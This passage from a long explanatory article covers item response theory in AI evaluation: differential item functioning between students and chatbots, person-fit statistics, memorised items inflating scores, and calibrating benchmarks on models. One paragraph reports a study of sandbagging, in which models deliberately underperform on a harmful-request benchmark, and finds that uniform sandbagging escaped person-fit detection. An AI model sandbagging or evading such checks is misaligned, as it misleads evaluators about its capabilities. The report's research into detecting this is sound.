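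Combining such a prediction with 30 human answers would reduce the standard error from about 0.41 to 0.38 logits, whereas a pretest with 200 people gives about 0.16 without any prediction. The equally likely profiles in the fraction study would add more information, equivalent to about seven human answers per item with Gemini 3.0 Flash, if the testing body could correct the overall level of the estimates. A prior that is too low on average, as the ENEM ratings were, would lower every difficulty estimate, so the testing body would first have to correct it using items that people have already answered.

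None of the methods can yet replace a human field test. Besides difficulty, a field test measures discrimination and shows which wrong options attract strong candidates. Ratings and comparisons of difficulty provide neither, and simulated answers give only rough estimates of both. In Maeda's study, the estimated discriminations correlated at 0.50 with the real ones, compared with 0.97 for the simulated human field test.

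## Does a score mean the same for an AI system as for a person?

People use test scores to draw conclusions about more than performance on the test. Psychometricians use "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so a score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another.

GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated bar exam. A reader could conclude that it can answer those questions, that it knows the law they cover, or that it can do what lawyers with a similar score can do. The marked answers are enough to support the first conclusion. The second also requires reason to think GPT-4 would do about as well on other questions about the same material. The third goes furthest, because the exam tests only some of the skills a lawyer's work requires. Human candidates who pass have usually studied law for years and picked up untested skills,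 such as checking that a case exists before citing it. A language model can learn to answer exam questions without learning to do that.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the danger "false certification". They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The example doesn't show that the lawyers trusted the system because of its exam results, but a bar exam score would not predict this kind of failure. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* describes a similar gap in earlier models, which outscored human chemists in every topic area but could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge their own performance.

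### Equal ability, equal chances

The ability scale rests on measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to ability in the same way in every group. For a single item, this means

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

A person and an AI system with the same ability should have the same chance of answering a test question correctly. If they don't, the question has differential item functioning (DIF).

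To find differential item functioning (DIF), an analyst has to compare people of equal ability from different groups, because a difference in average scores doesn't establish it. Locatelli and colleagues found that on the 2022 ENEM, candidates from the poorest of eight social groups got 47% of the questions right and those from the richest got 77%. The items could still work the same way in both groups if the richer candidates had learned more of the material.

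DIF is uniform if the item favours the same group at every ability level, for example when the two groups' curves are equally steep but differ in difficulty. It is non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability. Briggs adds in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF does not prove an item unfair, because the item may test a relevant part of the subject in which one group is stronger.

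### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The most common check for DIF uses the total score as a stand-in for ability. The analyst sorts respondents by total score and counts right and wrong answers to one item in each group. Suppose 200 people and 100 AI systems all have the same total score, and they answer one of the items as follows:

| Respondents | Correct | Wrong | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
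| People | 140 (70%) | 60 | 2.33 |
| AI systems | 90 (90%) | 10 | 9.00 |

The odds ratio is 2.33/9, or 0.26. A ratio of 1 would mean that the item works equally well for both groups, and a ratio below 1 means that it is easier for the AI systems. A real test has many score levels, each with its own table, and the Mantel–Haenszel method combines them:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

Here A and B are the numbers of people who answered correctly and incorrectly, C and D are the same counts for AI systems, and N is the total number of people and AI systems at that score level. Score levels with more test-takers therefore get more weight.

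Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale that is symmetrical around zero:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

For α = 0.26, delta is about 3.2. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible, values from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and higher values as large, so the delta in the example is more than twice the threshold for a large effect. If 70% of people get an item right, the effect counts as large when at least about 82% of AI systems with the same total score get it right.

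ETS also requires statistical evidence. The Winsteps manual page *DIF* approximates this requirement as a difference that exceeds 0.43 logits by at least two standard errors. The example has a difference of 1.35 logits and a standard error of 0.37, so it passes. With 20 AI systems, the standard error would be 0.76, and the same percentages would be compatible with no DIF. The example needs about 60 independent AI systems to pass.

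Zwick (2012) reports in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the ETS rule for large effects often misses real differential item functioning, even with large samples. The flags can also be false alarms. According to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, when an analysis flags only about 5% of the items, many of the flags may be due to chance.

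### When the total score is itself distorted

Matching AI systems with people on total score works only if most of the test is fair to both groups. Suppose a group of AI systems would normally get 60% of a 40-item test right, but all of them have memorised the same ten items. They get those ten right and about 18 of the other 30, for a total of 28, or 70%. The analyst compares them with people who also scored 28. If the items are equally hard for people, they get about 70% right on every part of the test.

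The ten memorised items stand out, as they should. But the other 30 now look too hard for the AI systems, although nothing is wrong with these items. The systems get 60% of them right, compared with 70% for the matched people. That gives a delta of about −1.0, on the border of a moderate effect.

Analysts can reduce this problem by removing the flagged items from the total score and repeating the comparison. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group, but can worsen it when the DIF is balanced. If the systems have memorised all 40 items, the method detects no DIF, because the people they are matched with also answered every item correctly. More generally, according to Briggs, if every item favours one group, no comparison within the test can distinguish that advantage from higher ability.

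### One model is not a group

One AI system's answer to an item is not enough to estimate how a group of systems would perform on it. Running the system 100 times shows how consistent it is, but not how other systems would answer. If it has a mistaken belief about one drug, it may miss the same question in all 100 runs. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) that treats those runs as 100 respondents will then produce overwhelming evidence of DIF from a single error.

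Testing many models helps less than it may seem to, because models from one developer share training data and methods, and many public models are modified copies of others. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few original models. They also note that researchers have not agreed on what population of AI systems a sample should represent. The population of ENEM candidates is much easier to define. It is therefore safest to apply a DIF result for AI systems only to the models tested.

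### Checking a single response pattern

Person fit measures how well one respondent's pattern of right and wrong answers agrees with the items' known difficulties, so it works for a single model. The simplest statistic, G, counts the pairs of items in which the respondent missed the easier one but got the harder one right. Suppose a respondent answers five items, ordered from easiest to hardest, and gets only the first, third and fourth right. The respondent missed the second item but got two harder ones right, so G is 2. Dividing G by 6, its largest possible value for three correct answers out of five, gives a standardised version, G*, of 0.33.

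Other statistics, such as l<sub>z</sub>, use the item curves. l<sub>z</sub> is the log of the probability of the whole pattern of answers, minus the value expected at that ability, divided by the standard deviation. On a test of four Rasch items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, anyone who gets two right has an estimated ability of 0, whichever two they were. Getting only the two easy ones right has a probability of 41% and gives an l<sub>z</sub> of 0.9. Getting only the two hard ones right has a probability of 0.1% and gives an l<sub>z</sub> of −4.5, which suggests that something other than ability produced the answers.

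Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* describes an early method for detecting chatbot cheating on general chemistry exams. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, note that this work tested only ChatGPT 3.5 and a single fit statistic. They extended it to four statistics and three chatbots, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the chatbots two tests, 20 times each. One had 22 chemistry questions that 931 Israeli high-school students had answered, and the other had 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 examinees.

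In the main comparison, each chatbot's 20 runs made up 5% of the data. All three chatbots had significantly less human-like answer patterns on both tests, by all four statistics. The published test results imply that a random chatbot run fitted worse than a random student at least 94% of the time in chemistry and about 80–90% of the time on the entrance exam. The significance levels are too optimistic because 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent respondents, but the difference between chatbots and students is large. The chatbots also differed from one another on most of the statistics, so they did not share one typical "AI" pattern.

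Most of the differences between chatbots and students disappeared when chatbots made up 25% of the data. This is probably because the order of difficulty used in these statistics came from the same mixed data, so the chatbots' results helped define what was normal. A question bank has the advantage that its difficulties come from an earlier human calibration, so the chatbots' results would not shift them.

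Good person fit does not guarantee a meaningful score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the person-fit statistic l<sub>z</sub> to sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability, on a benchmark of harmful requests. The statistic detected models that sandbagged selectively but largely missed those that did so uniformly, because their answers looked like those of a less able model. The same study compared 8,911 pairs of models. In 41 pairs, the models' abilities were too similar for a 40-item test to separate, yet the models disagreed on a median of 1,052 items in the full set.

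### Where students and chatbots diverge

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues examined individual items rather than response patterns. They used the same chemistry test and 40 items from the entrance exam. They added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 to the three older chatbots, ran each chatbot 20 times, and pooled the answers.

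Their main method was logistic regression, which can detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the respondent's score on all the other items, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. A nonzero β₂ means that chatbots have an advantage or disadvantage on the item compared with students who have the same score, and a nonzero β₃ means that this difference changes with the score. The researchers flagged an item if one of these effects was statistically significant and the group terms improved the model's fit by at least a set amount. They flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance exam items.

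The table counts one flagged chemistry item with the unflagged ones because it did a poor job of separating stronger students from weaker ones and often produced false alarms in a check. The percentages are averages calculated from the published results for each item.

| Chemistry items | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 flagged as easier for chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| 5 flagged as harder for chatbots | 83% | 44% |
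| 13 others | 75% | 85% |
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |

The overall averages are close, but the chatbots and students differ greatly on both sets of items. On the logit scale, the chatbots are roughly two units above the students on the first set and nearly two below on the second. A test with more items of the second kind would have put the students ahead. Across all 22 items, the two groups' success rates correlate at about −0.07, compared with 0.42 on the Spanish specialty exams.

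Two chemistry experts looked for reasons and found that chatbots did well on items with a tempting misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions, and on items that required applying a rule consistently. Chatbots did badly on items with incomplete diagrams, subtle wording or several dependent calculations. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the experts knew which group each item favoured and did not examine unflagged items for comparison. The researchers also asked the chatbots for final answers only. A model that cannot write out its working may fail a long calculation it could otherwise do, so some of this DIF may come from the prompt.

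The researchers checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with 60 random students and repeating the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run, and most of its false alarms in chemistry came from items with poor discrimination. These results are reassuring about the method but not about the sample, because a closer imitation of the chatbot data would have used six students and counted each 20 times.

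The Mantel–Haenszel results in the same study need a correction. That method flagged 46 of the 62 items, including all 20 that logistic regression flagged, but the two methods disagreed on the direction of the difference for all 20. For example, Mantel–Haenszel listed a chemistry item that 80% of chatbots and 37% of students got right as harder for chatbots. The researchers probably read the odds ratio backwards. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the conflict as a real disagreement between the methods, which led them to run the false-alarm check. They prefer logistic regression because it produced fewer false alarms in that check.

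Language models playing human roles do not reproduce human differential item functioning (DIF). In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four models answered a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from real people's answers, so a testing body could not rely on simulated examinees to find unfair items.

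### Correct answers without the tested ability

An AI system that has seen an exam in training may recall the answers instead of working them out. On the earlier 45-item test, with a = 1, b = 1 and no guessing, a model whose ability is 0 should get about 12 items right. If it has memorised 15 of the 45 answers, it gets those items right and about eight of the other 30. Its estimated ability then rises from 0 to 1.05, which is from the human average to about the 85th percentile.

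Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that leaked questions may explain part of the newer chatbots' very high scores, but they did not test for this. Questions written after a model's training ended guard against leakage only if they do not closely copy old ones.

Wording can also give the answer away, for example when the correct option tends to be the longest. Human candidates can use such clues too, and the calibration already includes any advantage they gained. The clues distort the comparison only if AI systems use them more or less than people do. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that models relied on them in the Spanish exams. One model answered some PISA questions correctly without their images, which is more worrying, though guessing and information in the text probably explain some of those answers.

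Time limits can make a question look harder for people than it is. In an earlier example, candidates who ran out of time lowered the facility of the last question from 60% to 51%. If an AI system with no time limit also had a 60% chance of answering correctly, it would look about 0.37 logits more able than the average candidate when compared with the official figure, although it would be no more likely to answer correctly than the candidates who had time. The bias is largest on long exams that many people do not finish.

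Evaluators can test for some of these problems more easily with AI systems than with people, because a model can take the same question again without remembering the first attempt. Sühr and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind, such as changing the order of the answer options. An evaluator can also change the numbers in a calculation or show only the options without the question. A large drop in score on reworded questions suggests that the model had learned the original wording. But rewording can make a question harder for people too, so the evaluator needs human answers to both versions to check for this.

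### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in AI systems and develop tests made for AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died.

There are two main objections to interpreting an AI system's score as if it were a person's. Test makers calibrate items on a defined human population, which does not include AI systems, so the items may work differently for an AI system. The trait being measured may also not exist in the same form in an AI system. Psychologists define personality, for instance, by differences in how people think, feel and behave. Similar average scores for people and AI systems do not answer either objection. Average human scores on a personality questionnaire are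 near the middle of the scale, but a model that always picks the same option also scores near the middle, because some statements are worded in the opposite direction and scored in reverse.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test item about whether someone is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. The loading is the correlation between the answer and the trait, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the item's loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

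The example is weak evidence about exams. The human loading describes differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 loading describes random variation between runs of one model. A single person who took the questionnaire 100 times might also produce low loadings. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. Personality items also have no correct answers, so a model that answers randomly can get an average score. The same model will fail a chemistry exam, which makes a high exam score much harder to attribute to random answering. The DIF results from the chemistry test are more relevant to exams, and they too are evidence against measurement invariance.

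Nguyen and colleagues had replied to the general objection before this paper appeared. They concede that it is debatable whether human tests are valid for AI systems, because models and people may solve problems differently and "proficiency" may not mean the same thing for both. They still think validated human tests are better than unvalidated benchmarks, especially for comparing models with people, and they call for tests validated on AI systems as well.

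This reply is right about the quality of the questions and the human side of the comparison. A benchmark with unchecked items and a baseline of six volunteers has the same problem with invariance, plus an unreliable answer key and an unknown reference group. But better human data cannot show that an item measures the same ability in a model as in a person. The two positions are also closer than they look, because Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing AI systems with people on human tests can be informative and that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They object to treating the result as a measurement of a human trait without further evidence.

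### Conclusions that do not need invariance

Even if the items have DIF, an evaluator can report how many of them a system answered correctly and what share of candidates did worse on the same items. These figures describe one test under stated conditions, and they can be useful on their own, for example to a testing body that wants to know whether a chatbot could pass its exam.

A single ability estimate is harder to defend. If only a few items have DIF, the evaluator can remove them and check whether the estimate changes. If as many items have DIF as on the chemistry test, separate results for each kind of item are more informative than one θ, which depends on how many of each kind the test contains. The evaluator can also try new items on the same material. A system that does equally well on those probably has a general ability to answer such questions, even if it does so differently from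 people.

The statistical checks often cannot be used on the strongest models of late 2026, because these models answer every item correctly. A perfect score always has a G of zero, and the only people with the same total score also answered every item correctly, so neither person fit nor DIF can reveal a difference. A perfect score is still good evidence that the system can answer questions of that kind, but it does not show that the questions measure the same thing in the system as in people.

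To conclude that an AI system can do what people with the same test score can do, an evaluator needs results from outside the test, such as a direct comparison of their work. Suppose 80% of lawyers with a certain bar exam score can write an acceptable brief, but AI systems with that score succeed only 50% of the time. The score would overstate the systems' ability to write briefs, even if every exam item were free of differential item functioning (DIF). If the systems succeeded 95% of the time, the score would understate their ability.

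Measurement invariance is also unnecessary when difficulty values serve as labels. If an evaluator asks a model which of two questions more students will miss, the students' answers determine the correct response. The label remains just as accurate even if the model answers both questions easily or solves them in a way no student would.

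## Should questions for AI systems be calibrated on AI systems instead?

Calibration on AI systems is better for comparing models with one another, but it cannot show how a model compares with people. As with examinees, a researcher collects many models' answers to the same questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits an IRT model to the results. A question's difficulty b describes how hard it is for those models, and θ = 0 is usually their average ability. This is much cheaper than recruiting examinees, because each model can answer thousands of questions and public leaderboards already store many of their answers.

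### Artificial crowds

*Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2019) describes an early test of the idea on small neural networks. The researchers trained 1,000 networks to judge sentence pairs and another 1,000 to decide whether a text was positive or negative. To make the networks differ in ability, they gave each one a random part of the training data and deliberately mislabelled some of it. They then compared how difficult the items were for the networks and for about 1,000 crowd workers.

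The rank correlation between item difficulties calibrated on people and on networks was 0.41 for sentence pairs and 0.33 for positive and negative texts. With a more complex type of network, it rose to 0.50 and 0.39. Difficulties calibrated separately on two halves of the crowd workers correlated at 0.99, so noise in the human data cannot explain the gap between people and networks. Lalor and colleagues warned that each set of difficulties is meaningful only for the population that produced it.

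They also expected more sophisticated models to agree better with people. The correlations from recent Spanish and German exams, 0.40 and about 0.33, are no higher, although ceiling effects probably lower them.

### Choosing items that separate strong models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, calibrated 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks on the answers of 12 language models. They used a four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit d to the curve:

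P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.7, even an extremely able model has only a 70% chance of giving the answer in the key. The method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the items' parameters. It predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for the same formula fitted by maximum likelihood.

Many items were too easy for the best models. Some had difficulties of about 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 items with the highest test information, used them to rank the strong models, and compared the result with a ranking from public websites where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.90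 for the selected items and 0.24 for all 41,871 items. These values fit a comparison of seven models, which form 21 pairs. In that case, the selected items ordered 20 pairs the same way as the voters, and the full set ordered 13.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers tested only seven models and had selected the items using those same models' answers. The selection may work less well for new models.

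### Adapting the test to the model

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the two-parameter model to calibrate six benchmarks on 102 language models. They tested the result on six other language models, evaluating 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each. Their adaptive test, Fluid Benchmarking, gives a model harder items as its training progresses.

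The table compares it with two simpler methods. The first number in each cell is the average error in predicting a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. The number in brackets measures how much the score fluctuated during training. A value of 10 means the score moved up and down about ten times as much as it changed overall.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability θ | Adaptive items, ability θ |
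|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 (29.0) | 14.1 (18.2) | 10.1 (10.7) |
| 100 | 16.9 (19.8) | 10.6 (17.8) | 8.7 (6.1) |
| 500 | 9.1 (10.2) | 8.4 (10.9) | 8.3 (4.9) |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in prediction comes from replacing the percentage correct with the ability estimate θ, and most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from choosing items adaptively. Adaptive selection also avoids mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

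Safety benchmarks can be shortened in a similar way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* calibrated more than 5,000 questions from eight such benchmarks on 192 models. Answers to 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance on the full set.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Calibrating questions on AI systems can also reveal faulty ones directly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models to examine 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have factual questions, and the other four require choosing the best of several responses to a request.

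Their method fits each item's curve twice, once with the upper limit d fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. The chance of matching the answer key rises with ability when d = 1, as it should, and falls when d = 0. The method flags an item if the falling curve fits better, which suggests that the key is wrong.

Suppose half of the weaker models match the key but only a tenth of the stronger ones do. A rising curve fits best when it is nearly flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61 per model. A falling curve can reproduce both percentages, with an average of −0.51. The method flags the item because the difference, 0.10, is positive.

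It flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged the answers for these figures because checking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the flags to choose items for review, not to correct keys automatically.

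### Separating abilities within a benchmark

The methods above give each model one ability per benchmark or one overall. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the US research institute released in September 2026, allows several abilities at once. In a common two-ability version of IRT,

log-odds of a correct answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − δ

where δ reflects how hard the item is. If a₁ is large and a₂ is near zero, success on the item depends almost entirely on the first ability.

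Ai2 used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The analysis found two main dimensions that matched these categories, although it did not use the categories as input. Some benchmarks did not fit their category. BBQ, which tests for social bias, depended more on reasoning than on safety, probably because its questions require keeping track of who did what. On WMDP, which covers knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers, models that reasoned better tended to score lower, because the benchmark counts refusing or failing to provide the knowledge as success.

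In HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, questions about copyrighted text had much less to do with safety than the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also reports that a single ability does not explain models' results on HarmBench, but cautions that the statistics do not identify the additional abilities. An analyst has to name them by reading the questions, and testing another set of models might reveal different abilities.

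### Few models, and related ones

Most of these studies have far fewer respondents than a human calibration has. The table gives the standard error of the Rasch difficulty for an item that 60% of respondents answer correctly, using the same approximation as for human examinees.

| Independent respondents | Standard error of b, in logits |
|---|---|
| 12 models, as in PSN-IRT | 0.59 |
| 21 models | 0.45 |
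| 114 models, as in the benchmark audit | 0.19 |
| 300 people | 0.12 |
| 4,000 people | 0.03 |

With 21 AI models, the 95% range for an item's difficulty is almost two logits wide. Estimating discrimination and the curve's limits takes even more respondents than estimating difficulty. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calibrated 217,268 questions on 172 AI models and found that the two- and three-parameter statistical models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model. They think 172 AI models were probably too few. They also trained a program to predict an item's machine difficulty from its text, so that new questions would not need answers from many AI models.

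PSN-IRT is the most extreme case, estimating four parameters per item from only 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 items must share a pattern with another item, and the answers alone give no reason to assign those items different parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that the parameters were stable when they reran the analysis on random subsets of the items, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. But they used the same 12 models each time, so this does not show that other models would give similar parameters.

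The upper limit d is especially hard to interpret with so few models. If all 12 miss an item, its answer key may be wrong, or the item may be too hard for them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low upper limits in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, partly to flawed questions. The audit with 114 models flagged only 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond items it examined, which suggests most of these items were hard rather than faulty.

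*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods, including the kind of neural network that PSN-IRT uses, in 18,000 simulated conditions. Traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the models were few or their abilities were not normally distributed.

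Land and Bikel repeated their audit on real data with fewer models to measure the effect of panel size. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the share with a wrong key was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. Finding an obviously wrong key evidently takes far fewer models than estimating an item's difficulty precisely.

The standard errors above also assume that the models are independent. Suppose 21 models come from seven families of three, and deviations from the expected answers correlate at 0.5 within a family but not between families. The 21 models then carry as much information as

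21 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 10.5

independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.63. Adding a fourth model to each family would raise the effective number only to 11.2. Adding seven unrelated models instead would raise it to 16.

Land and Bikel reduced this problem by never including two models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. They acknowledge the effective number is still below 114. Nobody knows how far below, because developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to show how closely their models are related.

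### Difficulties that go out of date

A machine-calibrated bank goes out of date quickly because models improve much faster than school cohorts do. Suppose half the models in a panel answer an item correctly, and the next generation is three logits more able. Each new model then has a 95% chance of answering correctly. If a researcher recalibrates the item on 21 new models of equal ability, there is a 36% chance that all of them get it right. The item would then have no finite difficulty estimate. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer.

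Hofmann and colleagues point out that when items are calibrated on AI models, those that no model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test quickly moves a stronger new model to these items, but their identical ratings don't show which are harder. The researchers recommend regularly updating the item parameters with new models' answers.

Frequent updates require a steady supply of item-level results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared store for them and includes a small item response theory (IRT) analysis that suggests GPQA may soon go from hard to saturated. Each update must also be linked to the previous one through shared items. If new training data make one topic much easier for models, the difficulty of the items on that topic drifts.

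### Using probabilities instead of right and wrong answers

If new models are scarce, a researcher can try to get more information from each one. Takayama and Shimizu do this by using the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Ordinary marking counts a model as correct whether it assigns 0.55 or 0.99, although 0.99 is stronger evidence of ability.

Their method is called fractional-response IRT. For each answer, an ordinary analysis adds log P(θ) to the total if the answer is right and log(1 − P(θ)) if it is wrong. The fractional method adds

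q × log P(θ) + (1 − q) × log(1 − P(θ))

where q is the probability assigned to the correct option. If q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary formula, so the same analysis can include models that provide only right or wrong answers.

In simulations with 100 items, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with only right or wrong answers reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with only right or wrong answers. But adding a few models with only right or wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities made the item parameters less accurate, because the method gives precise and noisy observations the same weight.

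The gain from using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks depends on how much the probabilities vary. When the curve predicts a success rate of 60%, the marks have a variance of 0.24. The simulated probabilities had a variance of only about 0.012, which makes each one about 20 times as informative as a mark. Takayama and Shimizu based this value partly on how much a model's probabilities change across repeats of the same query. But equally able models can know different facts. If 60% of them assign 0.99 to the correct option and the rest assign 0.01, the variance is about 0.23, and the probabilities are hardly more informative than marks. The real gain is probably somewhere between these cases.

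The researchers also applied the method to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, using probabilities for 6,487 model entries and right or wrong answers for 79. Twenty-two models had both. With the item parameters fixed, the typical standard error of these 22 models' ability estimates was 0.126 from probabilities, 0.502 from right or wrong answers, and 0.175 from both together.

Ability estimates based on right and wrong answers also tended to be higher than those based on probabilities, probably because marking an answer right or wrong leaves out how much probability the model assigned to it. A model that assigns a probability of 60% to the correct option on every question will always choose that option and score 100%, but its average probability is only 60%. The two kinds of data also came from different leaderboards with different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

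Even with thousands of entries, the estimated discrimination was zero for 3,697 questions, about a quarter of MMLU, meaning that those questions did not help distinguish between entries. Some developers also don't release probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering doesn't provide a simple probability for each option. The method is therefore hardest to apply to many of the strongest models, which are also the hardest to calibrate items for.

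### What each scale supports

| Question | Items calibrated on people | Items calibrated on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model compare with a defined group of people? | Yes, if the items work the same way for both | No |
| Which of two strong models is better? | Often not, because of the ceiling | Yes, if the items suit their level |
| Which items do people find hard? | Yes | Only roughly |
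| Which items may have a wrong key? | Yes | Yes, with enough strong models |

A model's ability on a machine scale depends on which other models the researcher included. In the MMLU analysis, θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the leaderboard entries for which probabilities were available. If users uploaded another thousand copies of a weak model and the researcher recalibrated, the average would fall and every other model's θ would rise, even though none of those models had changed. Testing bodies avoid this problem by sampling people from a defined population, but there is no defined population of AI systems to sample from.

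Calibrating questions on AI systems also requires measurement invariance, in this case across families of models. In the MMLU questions on government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band, with different average probabilities from other models of the same estimated ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, but cautions that such small groups of related models may not be enough to estimate separate item parameters.

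### Calibrating on people and models together

A joint calibration could combine the advantages of both scales. People and models would answer the same anchor items, and models could also answer items too hard to measure people's ability well. The analyst would estimate separate ability distributions for people and models but a single set of parameters for each anchor item. Setting the mean of human ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 would keep the human reference, and the harder items would extend the scale upwards.

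Linking through anchor items works only if those items have the same curve for people and models. If a few do not, the analyst can give them separate parameters for each group and use the rest as anchors, but if many do not, the result depends on which anchors the analyst chooses. On the chemistry test that Zeinfeld and colleagues analysed, linking through the items that favoured chatbots instead of those that favoured students would raise the chatbots' estimated abilities by about four logits.

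Machine difficulty cannot replace human difficulty, even when the average difference between them is well estimated. Suppose that difference varies from item to item with a standard deviation of one logit. Twenty anchors would then estimate the average difference with a standard error of about 0.22 logits. But if only models had answered a new item, its estimated difficulty for people would typically be wrong by about one logit, however many models answered it. Answers from four people would give about as good an estimate.

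Strong models would also add little to calibrating ordinary exam items, even if invariance held perfectly. A model with a 95% chance of answering an item correctly provides only about a fifth as much information about its difficulty as a person with a 60% chance. Weaker models would be more useful.

Takayama and Shimizu describe several attempts to combine people and models. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) asked 155 people and about 70 AI systems general questions, and used their answers to jointly estimate several skills and the items' characteristics. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos added answers from language models to a small human sample, and the results depended on how they combined the two. Ebara, Kawazoe and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical scenarios on medical ethics to three physicians and four language models, and treated repeated runs of a model as separate respondents. Three physicians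 are too few to represent the profession, and repeated runs do not increase the number of independent models.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* takes a more limited approach with its questionnaire on digital skills. The analysis kept the distances between answer options that had been estimated from people, but re-estimated the difficulty of each statement from the language model's answers. The results show which statements were relatively harder for the simulated people, but not whether the statements as a whole were easier or harder for them than for real people, because the average difficulty was set to zero for the model's answers.
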